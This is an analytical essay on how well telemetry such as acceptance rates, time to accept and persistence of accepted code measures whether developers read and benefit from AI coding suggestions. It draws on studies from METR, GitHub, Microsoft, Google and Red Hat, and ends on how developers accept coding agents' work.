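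The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had done so by 20 percent. But tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers accepted just under 44 percent of what the AI generated, a figure that excludes three who used their own Cursor accounts.

A rate of 44 percent can't fairly be compared with the published rates for inline completion, though it would look excellent beside them. These developers, like Ansible Lightspeed's users, had mostly asked for the code, and Becker and colleagues write of accepted "generations" although Cursor's dashboard supplied counts of lines. The two sets of researchers also interpret their rates very differently. GitHub reports a rate of around 30 percent among the signs of Copilot's success at Accenture, whereas Becker and colleagues cite their higher rate as evidence that the AI was unreliable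 and wasted people's time.

The second interpretation makes sense once the cost of evaluating code enters the sum. Let $p$ be the chance that a developer accepts a suggestion, $s$ the time an accepted suggestion saves, and $c$ the time spent requesting, awaiting and checking each suggestion, accepted or not. The average time saved per suggestion is then

$$p \times s - c$$

Suppose a developer accepts 44 percent of an agent's attempts, saves two minutes with each acceptance, and spends one minute on every attempt. She loses about seven seconds per attempt. Another developer accepts only 25 percent of the grey text that appears, saves one minute each time, and needs five seconds to judge it. He gains ten seconds per suggestion with a much lower acceptance rate. The rate contains $p$ and nothing else. (If accepted code turns out to be wrong, $s$ may even be negative.)

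One developer in the trial reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the changes away. Others accepted code and then spent a long time simplifying it. All of the developers said they needed to modify the AI's code, and three quarters said they read every line of it. If these reports are accurate, some of the lost time was spent checking the code, and a developer who skipped the reading could have had a higher acceptance rate and also finished faster.

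Becker and colleagues don't report whether the developers who accepted most were also the ones who slowed down most, so the trial provides no correlation to compare with 0.24. But it does weaken the inference from feeling productive to being productive, because its experienced developers felt 20 percent faster while working 19 percent slower. If acceptance tracks how productive people feel, it can stay fairly high while productivity falls.

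The slowdown was measured in early 2025, among experts working on large projects they knew very well. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment that began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and those are likely to be the tasks where it helps most. METR also judged that developers were probably getting a bigger speed-up by early 2026. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 19 percent figure can't be taken as a fact about current tools.

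However, developers' sense of their own productivity does not become a better measure as the tools improve. METR's May 2026 survey asked developers separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. METR (2026) describes such surveys as a useful complement to other evidence, but a flawed one, mainly because people have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions accurately. The distinction between speed and value is still useful, because an agent can help someone finish many tasks that were hardly worth doing, and the acceptance rate would count them all as successes.

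### Acceptance as a sign of trust

Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2024) at Google instead treated acceptance as a sign of trust. They argue that a developer who accepts code makes herself vulnerable to its faults in the hope of benefiting from it. For *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*, they interviewed 12 Google developers about what made them trust AI-written code, then analysed a million multi-line suggestions shown to 59,000 developers.

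They found that the odds of acceptance were 30 percent higher for developers with "readability" in a language, a Google qualification that shows mastery of the company's style rules for it. An increase of that size would raise an acceptance rate of 25 percent to about 30 percent. Developers who had recently written a lot in the language also accepted more than those who had written little or none. The odds were 21 percent lower in test files.

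These findings suggest that knowledge makes people accept more suggestions. An expert can quickly see that a suggestion is right. Google's model was also trained on code that had passed the company's reviews, so it probably wrote in a style that experts recognised. By contrast, one interviewee had very little trust in a C++ suggestion because they couldn't judge it.

But developers who had been at Google for less than six months also had 7 percent higher odds of accepting a suggestion than those with one to three years there, and those with three to five years had slightly lower odds. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with the results on expertise. One possible explanation is that developers can know a language well without knowing the company. A newcomer may write excellent Python but accept a suggestion that uses a certain library because they don't know the team abandoned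 it last year. If so, high acceptance can come from both expertise in a language and ignorance of the company, even in the same person.

Even when the model was extremely confident that a developer would accept its suggestion, developers accepted it only about half the time. Brown and colleagues attribute this to personal preference, as de Moor and colleagues did at JetBrains. They also note that a developer may accept a suggestion and delete it immediately, in which case the acceptance is little evidence of trust.

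Brown and colleagues say the aim should be an *appropriate* level of trust, because too much is risky. But their measure doesn't distinguish appropriate trust from excessive trust, since accepting a faulty suggestion counts the same as accepting a correct one. Later in the paper, they still expect better design to raise acceptance rates "and, by extension", productivity, which repeats the assumption that GitHub's survey was supposed to test.

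### What a high rate predicts

Suppose a manager knows only that Ana accepts 40 percent of suggestions and Ben 10 percent. The manager can predict with some confidence that Ana will also accept more of next week's suggestions, because past acceptances predicted later ones well in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*. Ana is also somewhat more likely to say that the assistant makes her productive. But the manager can't tell from these rates whether Ana will finish a given task before Ben, or whether she has read more of the code she accepted.

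Ziegler and colleagues recommend the rate for the narrower job of comparing small changes to the model behind a single tool. If GitHub gave a new version to a random half of its users and changed nothing else, a two-point rise in acceptance would mean that those users found the new suggestions more appealing. GitHub would still have to check whether the suggestions had become more correct or only more convincing, because either would lead developers to accept more of them.

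## Time to accept and checking that happens afterwards

Time to accept seems a better guide to reading than the acceptance rate, because it limits how long a developer could have read a suggestion before accepting it. If Ana presses Tab two seconds after a suggestion appears, she had at most two seconds to read it first. But if Ana usually takes two seconds and Ben takes eight, Ben isn't necessarily more careful. Ana may do most of her reading after she presses Tab, and Ben may spend six of his eight seconds answering a message.

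### When the clock starts and stops

Time to accept is measured from when the grey text appears, so it excludes any wait for the model. That wait can matter because a developer can use it to work out what the code should look like. Meta's tool could take more than two seconds to generate a large suggestion, according to *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring*. A developer who has spent those two seconds picturing the loop she wants may need only a glance to see that the suggestion matches it.

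It isn't always clear when a suggestion appeared. VS Code can keep a suggestion on screen while the developer types the same text. Suppose the grey text reads `return price * 1.2`, and Ana reads it while typing `return` herself, then presses Tab. She has been looking at the suggestion for three seconds, but a program that restarts the clock at each letter will record a fraction of a second. Meta's tool dismissed its suggestion at every keystroke, so the same three seconds could be split into several short displays. VS Code may also reuse a stored suggestion. If Ana first saw it a minute ago, timing from its second appearance leaves out her first reading.

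The chained edits that Copilot offers during a rename make this worse. In an example from *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, they change `fish` to `food` in three places in one file and in a call in another. By the third Tab, the developer knows what change to expect, and half a second may be enough to check it. Half a second is less clearly enough for the call in the other file, which she may not have opened that day. The Copilot team's key metrics for comparing versions include the time it takes to display a suggestion, but not the time developers take to accept it.

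The moment of acceptance can be just as uncertain when a developer accepts a suggestion in parts, which Microsoft reports to toolmakers as separate events. Suppose Ana accepts a ten-line function line by line over 20 seconds, reading each line before she takes it. Her time to accept is 20 seconds if it is measured to the last line, but only two seconds if it is measured to the first, which makes her careful reading look hasty.

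Developers also don't necessarily read a suggestion the whole time it is on screen. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, interviewed 53 people with programming experience about watching AI-written code appear bit by bit, as it does in many chat tools. About 60 percent said that when the pace didn't suit them, they waited until the code was complete before reading it. Some switched to another tab in the meantime, and one described turning to a paper. Measuring from the first word would count all of this as time spent on the code.

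Two further problems are easier to fix. Longer suggestions take longer to read, so a developer whose assistant mostly offers closing brackets will look careless beside one who gets whole functions, unless the analyst allows for length. And one long absence can swamp an average. If Ana accepts 20 suggestions in two seconds each and leaves another on screen for ten minutes while she gets coffee, her mean time is about 30 seconds, though her median is still two. (Students' average viewing times in the data of Hutchison and colleagues ran from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds, even though every suggestion was a single line.)

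### Accepting first and checking later

The most detailed evidence on what developers do before and after they accept a suggestion comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), a Microsoft Research study. In it, 21 programmers at the company each did a short task with Copilot, such as training a simple classifier or adding a feature to existing code. They had about 20 minutes and took 12 on average. Eleven had never used Copilot before.

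Right after the session, each participant watched a recording of it, divided at every moment when Copilot showed a suggestion or the participant acted on one. They chose one of twelve activity states for each segment, such as verifying a suggestion, writing new code, thinking about what to write next, waiting for Copilot, or not thinking about the code at all. The state "deferring thought for later" meant accepting a suggestion without completely verifying it but planning to do so afterwards. The participants supplied 3,137 labels.

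Participants accepted 34 percent of the 1,024 suggestions Copilot showed, with individual rates from 14 to 61 percent. They spent 22.4 percent of the average session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14 percent writing new code.

Participants used the deferral label 61 times. The table compares these suggestions with the ones they verified before acting.

| | Verified first | Deferred |
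|---|---|---|
| Average length | 69 characters | 76 characters |
| Share accepted | 70% or 80% | 98% |
| Chance of editing the accepted code | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mean checking time before acceptance | 3.96 s | 3.25 s |
| Share checked straight after acceptance | 19% | 53.2% |
| Mean checking time, including later checks | 7.03 s | 15.21 s |

(The paper gives the acceptance rate while verifying as 0.70 in its text and 0.80 in a table.) The 98 percent partly reflects how deferring is defined, since the definition includes accepting the suggestion. The average time before acceptance differs by only 0.7 seconds between the two groups, and times within each group vary by several seconds. No cut-off on time to accept could have reliably separated the suggestions the programmer had checked from the rest.

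When Mozannar and colleagues include checks made after acceptance, the suggestions that programmers accepted a little faster received about twice as much checking as the others. The median for deferred suggestions rose less than the mean, from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds, so a few long checks account for much of the increase in the mean. If the 15.21 seconds is an average over all deferred suggestions, including those that nobody checked straight away, the ones that were checked received an average of about 22 extra seconds (12 divided by 0.532).

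A quick acceptance is therefore poor evidence that the programmer never read the suggestion. Programmers went back to about a fifth of even the suggestions they had checked before accepting them.

### Why programmers put off checking

The table doesn't support the researchers' first guess, that programmers deferred checking when suggestions were long. The seven-character difference in length was well within what chance could produce. Their other explanations concern how the editor presents the code. Suggestions appear in grey, without the syntax highlighting that helps programmers tell names, keywords and strings apart, so some programmers accept a suggestion just to see it in colour.

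Others accept a line because they can't judge it without seeing the code that follows. In one of the study's examples, Copilot writes a class for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, one line at a time. One suggestion ends with an open bracket. A later one calls a function named `cost`, which doesn't exist yet. When Copilot then proposes `cost`, that function calls `hypothesis`, which doesn't exist either. A programmer can't confirm that the line calling `cost` works until she has seen the function, however long she studies the line. Accepting several lines and reading them together is a sensible way to check such code, although it produces a run of very short times to acceptance.

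de Moor and colleagues connect deferral with changes in how a developer is working. Moving between writing code she has already planned and exploring what the assistant can offer takes mental effort, and they say that developers often respond by accepting a snippet and validating it later.

Programmers edited more of the suggestions they accepted when they deferred checking (0.53) than when they verified first (0.18), partly because they filtered the suggestions later. When they verified first, they rejected 20 to 30 percent of suggestions, many of which would presumably have needed changes. When they deferred, they accepted nearly everything and sorted it afterwards. We can allow for this by comparing the share of *all* suggestions that programmers both accepted and left unedited. That share is between 57 percent (0.70 × 0.82) and 66 percent (0.80 × 0.82) when they verified first, and 46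 percent (0.98 × 0.47) when they deferred. The gap is 11 to 20 percentage points, compared with 35 points among accepted suggestions alone.

An edit also doesn't necessarily mean the programmer found a mistake, since she may have wanted the suggestion only as a template. Telemetry can at least record such edits, because some assistants check accepted code again later.

### The suggestions nobody went back to

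Programmers did not check 46.8 percent of deferred suggestions immediately after accepting them, though they probably checked some of these later. The figure covers only the next thing a programmer did, so if someone accepted four lines in a row and then read all four, the first three may not count as checked. Another programmer might have run the program to see whether it worked, which the study classes as debugging or testing rather than checking.

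Programmers probably did not make every check they had planned. Participants accepted about 350 suggestions. If each deferral label stands for one suggestion, they deferred checking on roughly one accepted suggestion in six, and on about one in twelve they deferred it and did not check straight afterwards. This is a small share, but the programmers accepted this code knowing that it still needed checking. If the code was wrong and they never returned to it, they had in effect accepted it without checking. An ordinary log records these acceptances in the same way as those that programmers returned to within seconds.

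The one-in-twelve figure is not a reliable estimate for ordinary work. Participants had less reason to check the code because nobody would have to maintain it, but knowing they would have to review a recording may have made them more careful. The labels also depend on what participants remembered and were willing to admit, and none quite fit accepting a line with no intention of ever checking it. The study used the August 2022 version of Copilot, which made short suggestions and had a much weaker model than today's.

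*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises the twelve states for reducing each moment to one activity. Its 76 participants did a programming task, then divided the recording into intervals of their own choosing and labelled each with an intention, one or more actions, the tools they used and an emotion. Participants who worked with AI focused more on evaluating and verifying code than those who worked without it. This difference may partly reflect habit, because the researchers had assigned people who rarely or never programmed with AI to the group without it. The researchers also suggested about 20 intervals for a task meant to fit into 25 minutes. Intervals of more than a minute are too long to show what somebody did in the seconds around a keypress, so the older study remains more useful for interpreting time to accept.

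### Rejections within 0.3 seconds

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, treat very fast decisions as blind only when they are rejections. They studied how long an assistant should wait before showing a suggestion. In their pilot studies, developers who rejected a suggestion within 0.3 seconds had consistently dismissed it without reading it, so the researchers used that threshold in a trial with nine regular users at a research institution.

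The trial had three phases. In the first, the assistant made a suggestion after every keystroke. In the second, it waited for a fixed pause of between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, depending on the day. In the third, the length of the pause adjusted to how many suggestions the developer had recently accepted.

| Phase | Suggestions | Accepted | Blind rejections, as a share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
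| No delay | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| Adjusted delay | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.36% |

The abstract reports that blind rejections fell from 8.3 to 0.36 percent, but the first number is a share of all suggestions and the second is a share of rejections. As a share of all suggestions, blind rejections fell from 8.3 to 0.3 percent, so the error makes little difference to the conclusion.

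Most of these rejections were probably accidental. A developer in the middle of a word is about to press another key whatever the screen shows, and that key dismisses any suggestion that has just appeared. To avoid this, Al Awad and colleagues measured the gaps between keystrokes and based their delays on the 97th percentile, which was 1.07 seconds when developers were writing code and 1.29 seconds when they were debugging. Only 3 percent of gaps were longer, so a developer who has paused for more than that has probably stopped typing.

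A similar floor would not identify blind acceptances as well, because almost any key can reject a suggestion by accident, while accepting one normally takes a particular key. Accidental acceptances can still happen when that key is Tab, which many programmers also use to indent a line. If grey text appears just as Ana presses Tab to indent, she accepts code she hasn't seen. A floor of 0.3 seconds would catch this, but it would also catch the follow-up edits in a rename and suggestions that Ana had already read while typing along with them. It would also miss a developer who waits for the grey text, sees that it is roughly the right shape, and presses Tab after a full second without reading a line.

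Any minimum time to accept would have to exclude the same cases and depend on how much code there was to read.

### How long ten lines take to read

Su and colleagues needed a reading speed for an eye-tracking experiment in which code appeared gradually. They started from the usual speed for silently reading English, 175 to 300 words a minute (200 to 340 milliseconds a word), and applied it to the tokens of a Java program. Two pilot studies confirmed that people with basic Java knowledge could follow the code comfortably at this pace. Some programmers will read faster, since this is a comfortable pace based on reading prose.

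Meta's multi-line suggestions had a median length of 325 characters, which would fill about ten lines of 32 characters. Assuming four characters to a token, this is about 81 tokens, and reading all of them would take between

$$81 \times 0.20 \approx 16 \text{ seconds} \quad\text{and}\quad 81 \times 0.34 \approx 28 \text{ seconds}$$

But programmers don't look at every token. In the eye-tracking study *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), more efficient programmers skipped more of the code, and by the end of a task programmers had looked at an average of 69 percent of the tokens. Multiplying the estimate by 0.69 lowers it to between 11 and 19 seconds.

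Measurements from code review give a similar result. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python files. Reviewers looked at one six-line passage with nested conditions for about 15 seconds on average, or 2.5 seconds a line. For a 25-line passage, the reported figures imply about 25 seconds, or one second a line. At these speeds, ten lines would take between 10 and 25 seconds. Reviewers spent less time on simple code that followed a pattern from earlier in the file than on complicated code of about the same length, so a minimum time based on length alone would be unfair to developers whose assistants mostly write routine code.

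Ten seconds is therefore a reasonable minimum for reading ten unfamiliar lines, but just looking at each line can take much less time. Khojah and colleagues treat a reader as processing what is at a point once her gaze has rested there for 200 milliseconds. One such pause on each of ten lines takes two seconds, so someone who accepts ten new lines faster than that has probably not looked at each line separately. Someone who takes between two and ten seconds may have skimmed the code or recognised the whole block as something she has written many times.

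These estimates are of little help with short suggestions. The deferred suggestions in the Microsoft study averaged 76 characters, or about 19 tokens. Allowing for skipped tokens, a suggestion of that length should take between 2.6 and 4.5 seconds to read. The median time before acceptance, 1.99 seconds, is below that range, which fits the participants' statements that they hadn't fully checked the code. But the mean, 3.25 seconds, is within the range, as is the mean for suggestions of nearly the same length that participants had verified. Two lines take so little time to read that ordinary differences in reading speed, or a moment's distraction, can make it impossible to tell from the timing whether anyone read them.

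A long time to accept does not prove close reading either, even when the developer is looking at the code the whole time. Khojah and colleagues told reviewers that an AI had written certain passages, although human programmers had written all of them. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for up to 60 percent longer, but the length of their eye movements across the code did not change, which the researchers interpret as the same level of thoroughness. Several reviewers believed that they had been more thorough with the labelled code. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not score how many each reviewer found, so the study cannot show whether the extra time helped.

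## Whether accepted code is still there minutes later

A developer who accepts a suggestion and checks it afterwards may leave a trace in the file, such as a corrected name or a deleted line. Ziegler and colleagues added measures of persistence to their study partly to catch these cases. They reasoned that a faulty suggestion wastes the developer's time twice, in reviewing it and in deleting it, although the acceptance rate counts it as a success. But comparing two pieces of text shows only how much of the text has changed, not why the developer changed it or left it alone.

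### From Tab to the ten-minute check

Suppose Ana's shop gives a 5 percent discount on large orders, and she accepts this line from the assistant:

`total = n * unit_price if n < 100 else n * unit_price * 0.95`

The line charges the full price for fewer than 100 units and the reduced price for 100 or more. When Ana presses Tab, the plugin stores the line's 60 characters and their position in the file. It can't just check the same position later, because Ana may have added code above the line. In *copilot internals*, the programmer thakkarparth007 worked out from the Copilot extension's code that version 1.57 searched a window of text around the insertion point 15 seconds, 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes after the acceptance.

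The plugin then needs a number for how far the text it finds differs from the text it stored. The usual choice is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Turning `cat` into `cart` takes one insertion, so the distance is 1. A program computes it by building up from shorter pieces. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ characters of one text and the first $j$ of the other, then

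$$d(i,j) = \min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they don't. The three options are deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one.

The last step is to apply a threshold. Ziegler and colleagues counted a suggestion as "unchanged" if it was still there exactly as the model wrote it, and as "mostly unchanged" if the Levenshtein distance was under 33 percent, presumably of the suggestion's length. They included the looser measure because a long suggestion that needs a few edits can still be a contribution. Ana's line would still count as mostly unchanged after up to 19 single-character edits. The extension that thakkarparth007 examined was more lenient. It compared whole words and counted a suggestion as "still in code" if the distance was less than half the suggestion's size.

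### A rename and a bug fix

Now suppose the shop's terms promise the discount only on orders of *more than* 100 units. Ana can correct the model's small mistake by changing `<` to `<=`. The table compares that correction with two other edits she might make.

| What Ana does | Edit distance | Mostly unchanged? | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renames `n` to `count` in all three places | 12 (20%) | Yes | None |
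| Types `=` after `<` | 1 (1.7%) | Yes | An order of exactly 100 units no longer gets the discount |
| Deletes everything after the first `unit_price` | 38 (63%) | No | No order gets the discount |

The rename counts for twelve times as much as the correction, although it makes no difference to any customer. Ana could do the rename without thinking about what the line calculates, but she can only make the correction if she has read the comparison and knows the shop's terms. The strict measure doesn't distinguish between the two edits, because it records both simply as changes. If we compare words instead, the rename still counts for three times as much, because it changes three of the line's 15 words (split at spaces) and the correction changes one.

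The threshold's effect also depends on the suggestion's length. If the suggestion had been `return n`, renaming `n` to `count` would have changed 50 percent of it, and it would have failed the test that Ana's longer line passes. In a 600-character block, a developer could make nearly 200 single-character edits, enough to rewrite several lines, and the block would still count as mostly unchanged.

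### Following the characters

VS Code has a more precise method, whose workings are public because the editor is open source. Microsoft's *Moves ARC telemetry tracking to core*, a change to the editor's code, counts "accepted and retained characters", or ARC. The editor doesn't search for the suggestion afterwards. It marks the characters that the suggestion inserted, follows them through every later edit, and counts how many are left after 30 seconds and after 2, 5, 10 and 15 minutes. (GitHub's *The road to better completions* also uses retained characters to judge its models.)

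This solves the problem of finding the code again, but it misses Ana's bug fix. When she types `=` after `<`, she adds a character and removes none, so the editor still counts 60 of 60 characters as retained. Renaming `n` removes three of the original characters and leaves 57.

Several details of the code affect what the count can show:

- It covers only suggestions the developer accepts whole. A developer who takes a suggestion one line at a time, perhaps because she is reading each line, doesn't appear in it.
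- The timers run on clock time. If Ana accepts the line and goes to lunch, it passes every check untouched.
- If the editor unloads the file, it cancels the remaining checks, so the later counts come only from files that stayed open.
- If Ana cuts the line and pastes it into another file, the count drops to zero even though the program still uses every character.
- Switching to another branch, a parallel version of the project, can replace the file's contents without anyone editing them. The editor flags these cases, and a comment in the code advises analysts to ignore them.

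The count also treats all later edits alike. It falls whether Ana rewrites the line herself, an automatic formatter rearranges it, or a second AI suggestion replaces it. Microsoft could separate these cases, because the editor labels each edit with its source, such as typing, formatting, an inline completion or chat. Microsoft uses these labels for a different report, on how many of the changed characters in a file came from each source. That report covers five-minute windows and longer periods that end when the developer commits or changes branch, or after ten hours if neither happens first.

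Outside researchers usually have less data. Dick, Bliem and colleagues (2026), in *FlightRecorder*, argue that existing studies rely on telemetry that can't distinguish edits by a coding agent from inline completions or human edits. One earlier tool had to use the size of an insertion to guess whether an AI had written it. Their extension saves a copy of the files after each completion or burst of agent edits. They tried it on 18 computer science students who spent an hour on a Python project, alone or in pairs, and obtained valid data from 16. The pairs hardly edited any code by hand. In one pair, the agent wrote a function and later added parameters to it at the students' request. A simple check would show that the function had changed, although neither student had typed the changes.

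The extension saves an agent's edit as soon as the agent applies it, before the developer can review it. If the edit later disappears, Dick and colleagues can infer that the developer probably rejected it, but the saved files would look much the same if she had kept it for a while and then deleted it.

VS Code now also lets companies export two "survival" scores for AI-written code, each from 0 to 1 and measured periodically after acceptance. One compares the accepted text with the later text using 4-grams, which are overlapping runs of four items such as characters. If the items are characters, Ana's correction changes three of the 57 runs in her line, so the score would at least reflect it. The other is a "no-revert" score, which, judging by its name, should fall when the developer restores what was there before. That would help distinguish a developer who builds on the AI's edit from one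 who undoes it, since both may change a lot of text.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes a simpler field in its coding assistant's telemetry for the percentage of AI-generated code that the user has modified. Like the edit distance, it shows how much the code changed but not why.

### Copilot's figures from 2022

Ziegler and colleagues calculated persistence for 2,019 of the Copilot users in their survey, then averaged the users' rates.

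| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

After ten minutes, 46 percent of accepted suggestions were intact, 30 percent had light edits, and 24 percent had heavy edits or were gone. Pooling all users' suggestions instead of averaging each user's rates gives almost the same results.

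Most of the editing happened quickly. Thirty-six percent of suggestions no longer counted as unchanged after 30 seconds, compared with 54 percent after ten minutes. This fits the evidence that programmers often accept code before they have finished checking it. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers edited such code much more often than code they had verified first. But a quick edit can equally be planned, as when a developer accepts a line knowing that she will have to replace a placeholder in it.

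Between five and ten minutes after acceptance, the share of suggestions that were mostly unchanged fell by one percentage point, while the share that were completely unchanged fell by five. So developers had done most of their heavy rewriting in the first five minutes but were still making small edits. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that accepted code at some point becomes part of the program, and that developers no longer attribute later changes to Copilot. For example, if Ana renames a variable eight minutes after accepting a line, she may be tidying the whole function, including the parts she wrote.

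Some of the decline may come from missing checks rather than editing. The persistence rate is the number of "unchanged" events divided by the number of acceptances. If a developer closes the editor after four minutes, the ten-minute check may never run, and a suggestion with no "unchanged" event would count as changed. The figures also come from a long-outdated model whose suggestions were typically short (accepted ones averaged about 53 characters), so the rates are a poor guide to how often developers edit today's longer suggestions.

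### Why persistence didn't match felt productivity

The survey score for productivity had almost no correlation with persistence per accepted suggestion. The highest correlation was 0.07, for suggestions mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, and the lowest was 0.00, for suggestions completely unchanged after ten minutes. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in the scores.

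Other persistence measures from the same study did much better, with correlations of up to 0.23. These divided by suggestions *shown*, and so included the acceptance rate as a factor:

$$\frac{\text{unchanged}}{\text{shown}} = \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{shown}} \times \frac{\text{unchanged}}{\text{accepted}}$$

Accounting for persistence weakened the acceptance rate's correlation with the productivity score. The acceptance rate alone had a correlation of 0.24. Multiplying it by the share of accepted code unchanged after 30 seconds lowered the correlation to 0.21, and using the share unchanged after ten minutes lowered it to 0.17.

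Users' persistence rates varied enough that a lack of variation can't be the main reason a correlation didn't appear. It may partly explain the result for the looser measure, where most users were within about ten points of the average. But rates for completely unchanged suggestions varied more, with a standard deviation of 16 or 17 points, and their correlation was no stronger.

More likely, high persistence combines good and bad experiences. A developer who accepts only closing brackets and obvious endings will hardly ever edit them, but they save her very little time. Another developer accepts a 15-line draft, rewrites a third of it, and is glad to have had it. Ziegler and colleagues make a similar point about suggestions that serve as templates. A third developer edits constantly because the suggestions are poor. Frequent editing therefore goes with both satisfaction and frustration,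 and the two can roughly cancel out across 1,763 people.

Persistence may still be useful for judging whether developers check code. The survey measured how productive people felt, and someone who checks everything may feel slower for it. To test whether persistence reflects checking, researchers would have to compare it with what developers had read or the errors they had caught.

### A stricter rule for Ansible

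Sahoo and colleagues used later edits to correct the acceptance rate. Their tool, Ansible Lightspeed, writes tasks, each of which names a module (a ready-made operation such as running a command) and sets the module's options. They counted a suggestion as a "strong acceptance" only if the user accepted it, didn't delete it, edited less than half of it, and left its critical parts, especially the module name, unchanged.

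They applied the rule by comparing each suggestion with the user's file, using a program that finds the longest matching passage and then repeats the search on either side of it. They also broke the code into its modules, options and values to see which parts users had edited. The 3,910 returning users received 62,099 suggestions and accepted 40,938.

| What users did after accepting | Suggestions | Share of accepted | Strong acceptance? |
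|---|---|---|---|
| Left the suggestion unedited | 24,811 | 60.6% | Yes |
| Edited less than half and kept the module | 5,672 | 13.9% | Yes |
| Edited less than half but changed the module | 306 | 0.7% | No |
| Edited half or more | 2,713 | 6.6% | No |
| Deleted the suggestion | 7,436 | 18.2% | No |

The stricter rule lowers the acceptance rate from 65.9 to 49.1 percent, a fall of nearly 17 percentage points. Deletions account for 12 of these points, heavy edits for a little over four, and the rule about module names for half a point.

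Sahoo and colleagues can't say why users deleted so many suggestions they had just accepted. They suggest that the grey text may have been hard to review, so users accepted it, looked more closely and then removed it. Users may also have been trying different descriptions to see what code each produced. If the first explanation is right, in many of these failed acceptances users were checking the code and rejecting what they didn't want.

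When users made small edits, they mostly changed only values, such as variable names, numbers and text. A model often can't predict these from a short description of the task, so changing them may take little thought. But the user still has to pay some attention to notice which values are wrong for her system.

Changes to the module look more serious, because the options that follow depend on it. Treating them as rejections is an improvement on counting characters, as it considers what the edited part does. But when Sahoo and colleagues examined 1,710 accepted suggestions in which users had changed the module, they found that many of the changes were matters of preference. In 20 percent, the user had only shortened the module's full name, for example from `ansible.builtin.debug` to `debug`, which refers to the same module. Another 20 percent swapped one module for another that could do the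 same job. About 21 percent involved the general-purpose modules for running commands, where users may have preferred a familiar method or may have been fixing a faulty command. In 12 percent, the user had reorganised the surrounding code, and 34 percent remained unexplained. (A suggestion could belong to more than one group.)

So even a rule designed for one language by people who know which parts of it matter will sometimes count a change of style as a rejection. Such a rule would be harder to write for Python, where a single character anywhere in the line may be critical.

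### What an untouched suggestion may mean

Four hypothetical developers each see the same 100 suggestions, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. Nobody edits correct code, and whoever finds a mistake fixes it within ten minutes.

| What the developer does | Accepted | Unchanged after ten minutes | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything first and rejects the wrong suggestions | 80 | 80 | 100% |
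| Accepts everything, then reads it and repairs the mistakes | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Accepts everything, reads nothing, and repairs the ten mistakes that make a test fail | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Accepts everything and never looks at it again | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The developer who reads every suggestion before accepting any and the one who never reads them both have perfect persistence, while the one who reads everything after accepting it has the lowest. The acceptance rate distinguishes the first two in this example only because all four developers saw the same suggestions. In real logs, a developer who accepts everything and edits nothing may just have easy work and a good model.

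Code can also stay the same because the developer has abandoned it. Ana might accept a function, decide to solve the problem another way, and leave the unused function in the file. It would still be unchanged at the ten-minute check, and perhaps a year later.

Developers may also leave code alone because they are afraid to change it. Suppose Ben accepts a dense pattern for recognising postcodes. It works on the three addresses he tries, but he has no idea how. He wants it to accept Irish postcodes too, but he doesn't dare change it, so he writes a separate rule underneath. If he had understood the pattern, he would have edited it, and the persistence rate would have gone down.

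### What an edited suggestion may mean

An edit is better evidence of attention than no edit, because somebody usually had to find the place and change it. When Ana changes `<` to `<=`, she has almost certainly read that part of the line. But the edit doesn't show that she read the rest, and she might still have missed that the discount should be 10 percent.

The same edit can also come from a late repair. Perhaps Ana did not read the line until a test for an order of 100 units failed six minutes later and the error message led her to it. The persistence check records the same change whether she found the mistake by reading or through a failed test. A log that included test runs could show whether the edit or the test failure came first, which would be more informative than a finer measure of edit distance.

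Many edits are matters of taste. Developers who rename every variable to fit their habits will have lower persistence than those who don't mind short names like `n`, even if both groups read the code equally carefully. A developer whose formatter rearranges each file on saving may have even lower persistence without making any decisions about the code.

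## Accepting and committing the work of coding agents

Pressing Tab inserts one suggestion into one file, but a coding agent may change a dozen files before the developer looks at any of them. The developer can accept the agent's work at several points. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model running in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The surrounding program carries it out, sometimes after asking the user's permission, and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next action. The loop ends when the model indicates that the task is finished.

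Suppose Ana asks an agent to add gift vouchers to her web shop, and the agent edits nine files and runs the tests twice. She can accept its work in four ways.

| Act | What Ana sees | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | One command or edit, before the agent carries it out | The agent waits, unless a setting lets it go ahead |
| Keeping a change | The edited files, with added and deleted lines marked | The edits stay in the files |
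| Committing | A list of changed files and a message describing the changes | The changes stay uncommitted, unless the agent commits them itself |
| Merging a pull request | All the changes, a description and the test results | The pull request stays open, unless a rule merges it automatically |

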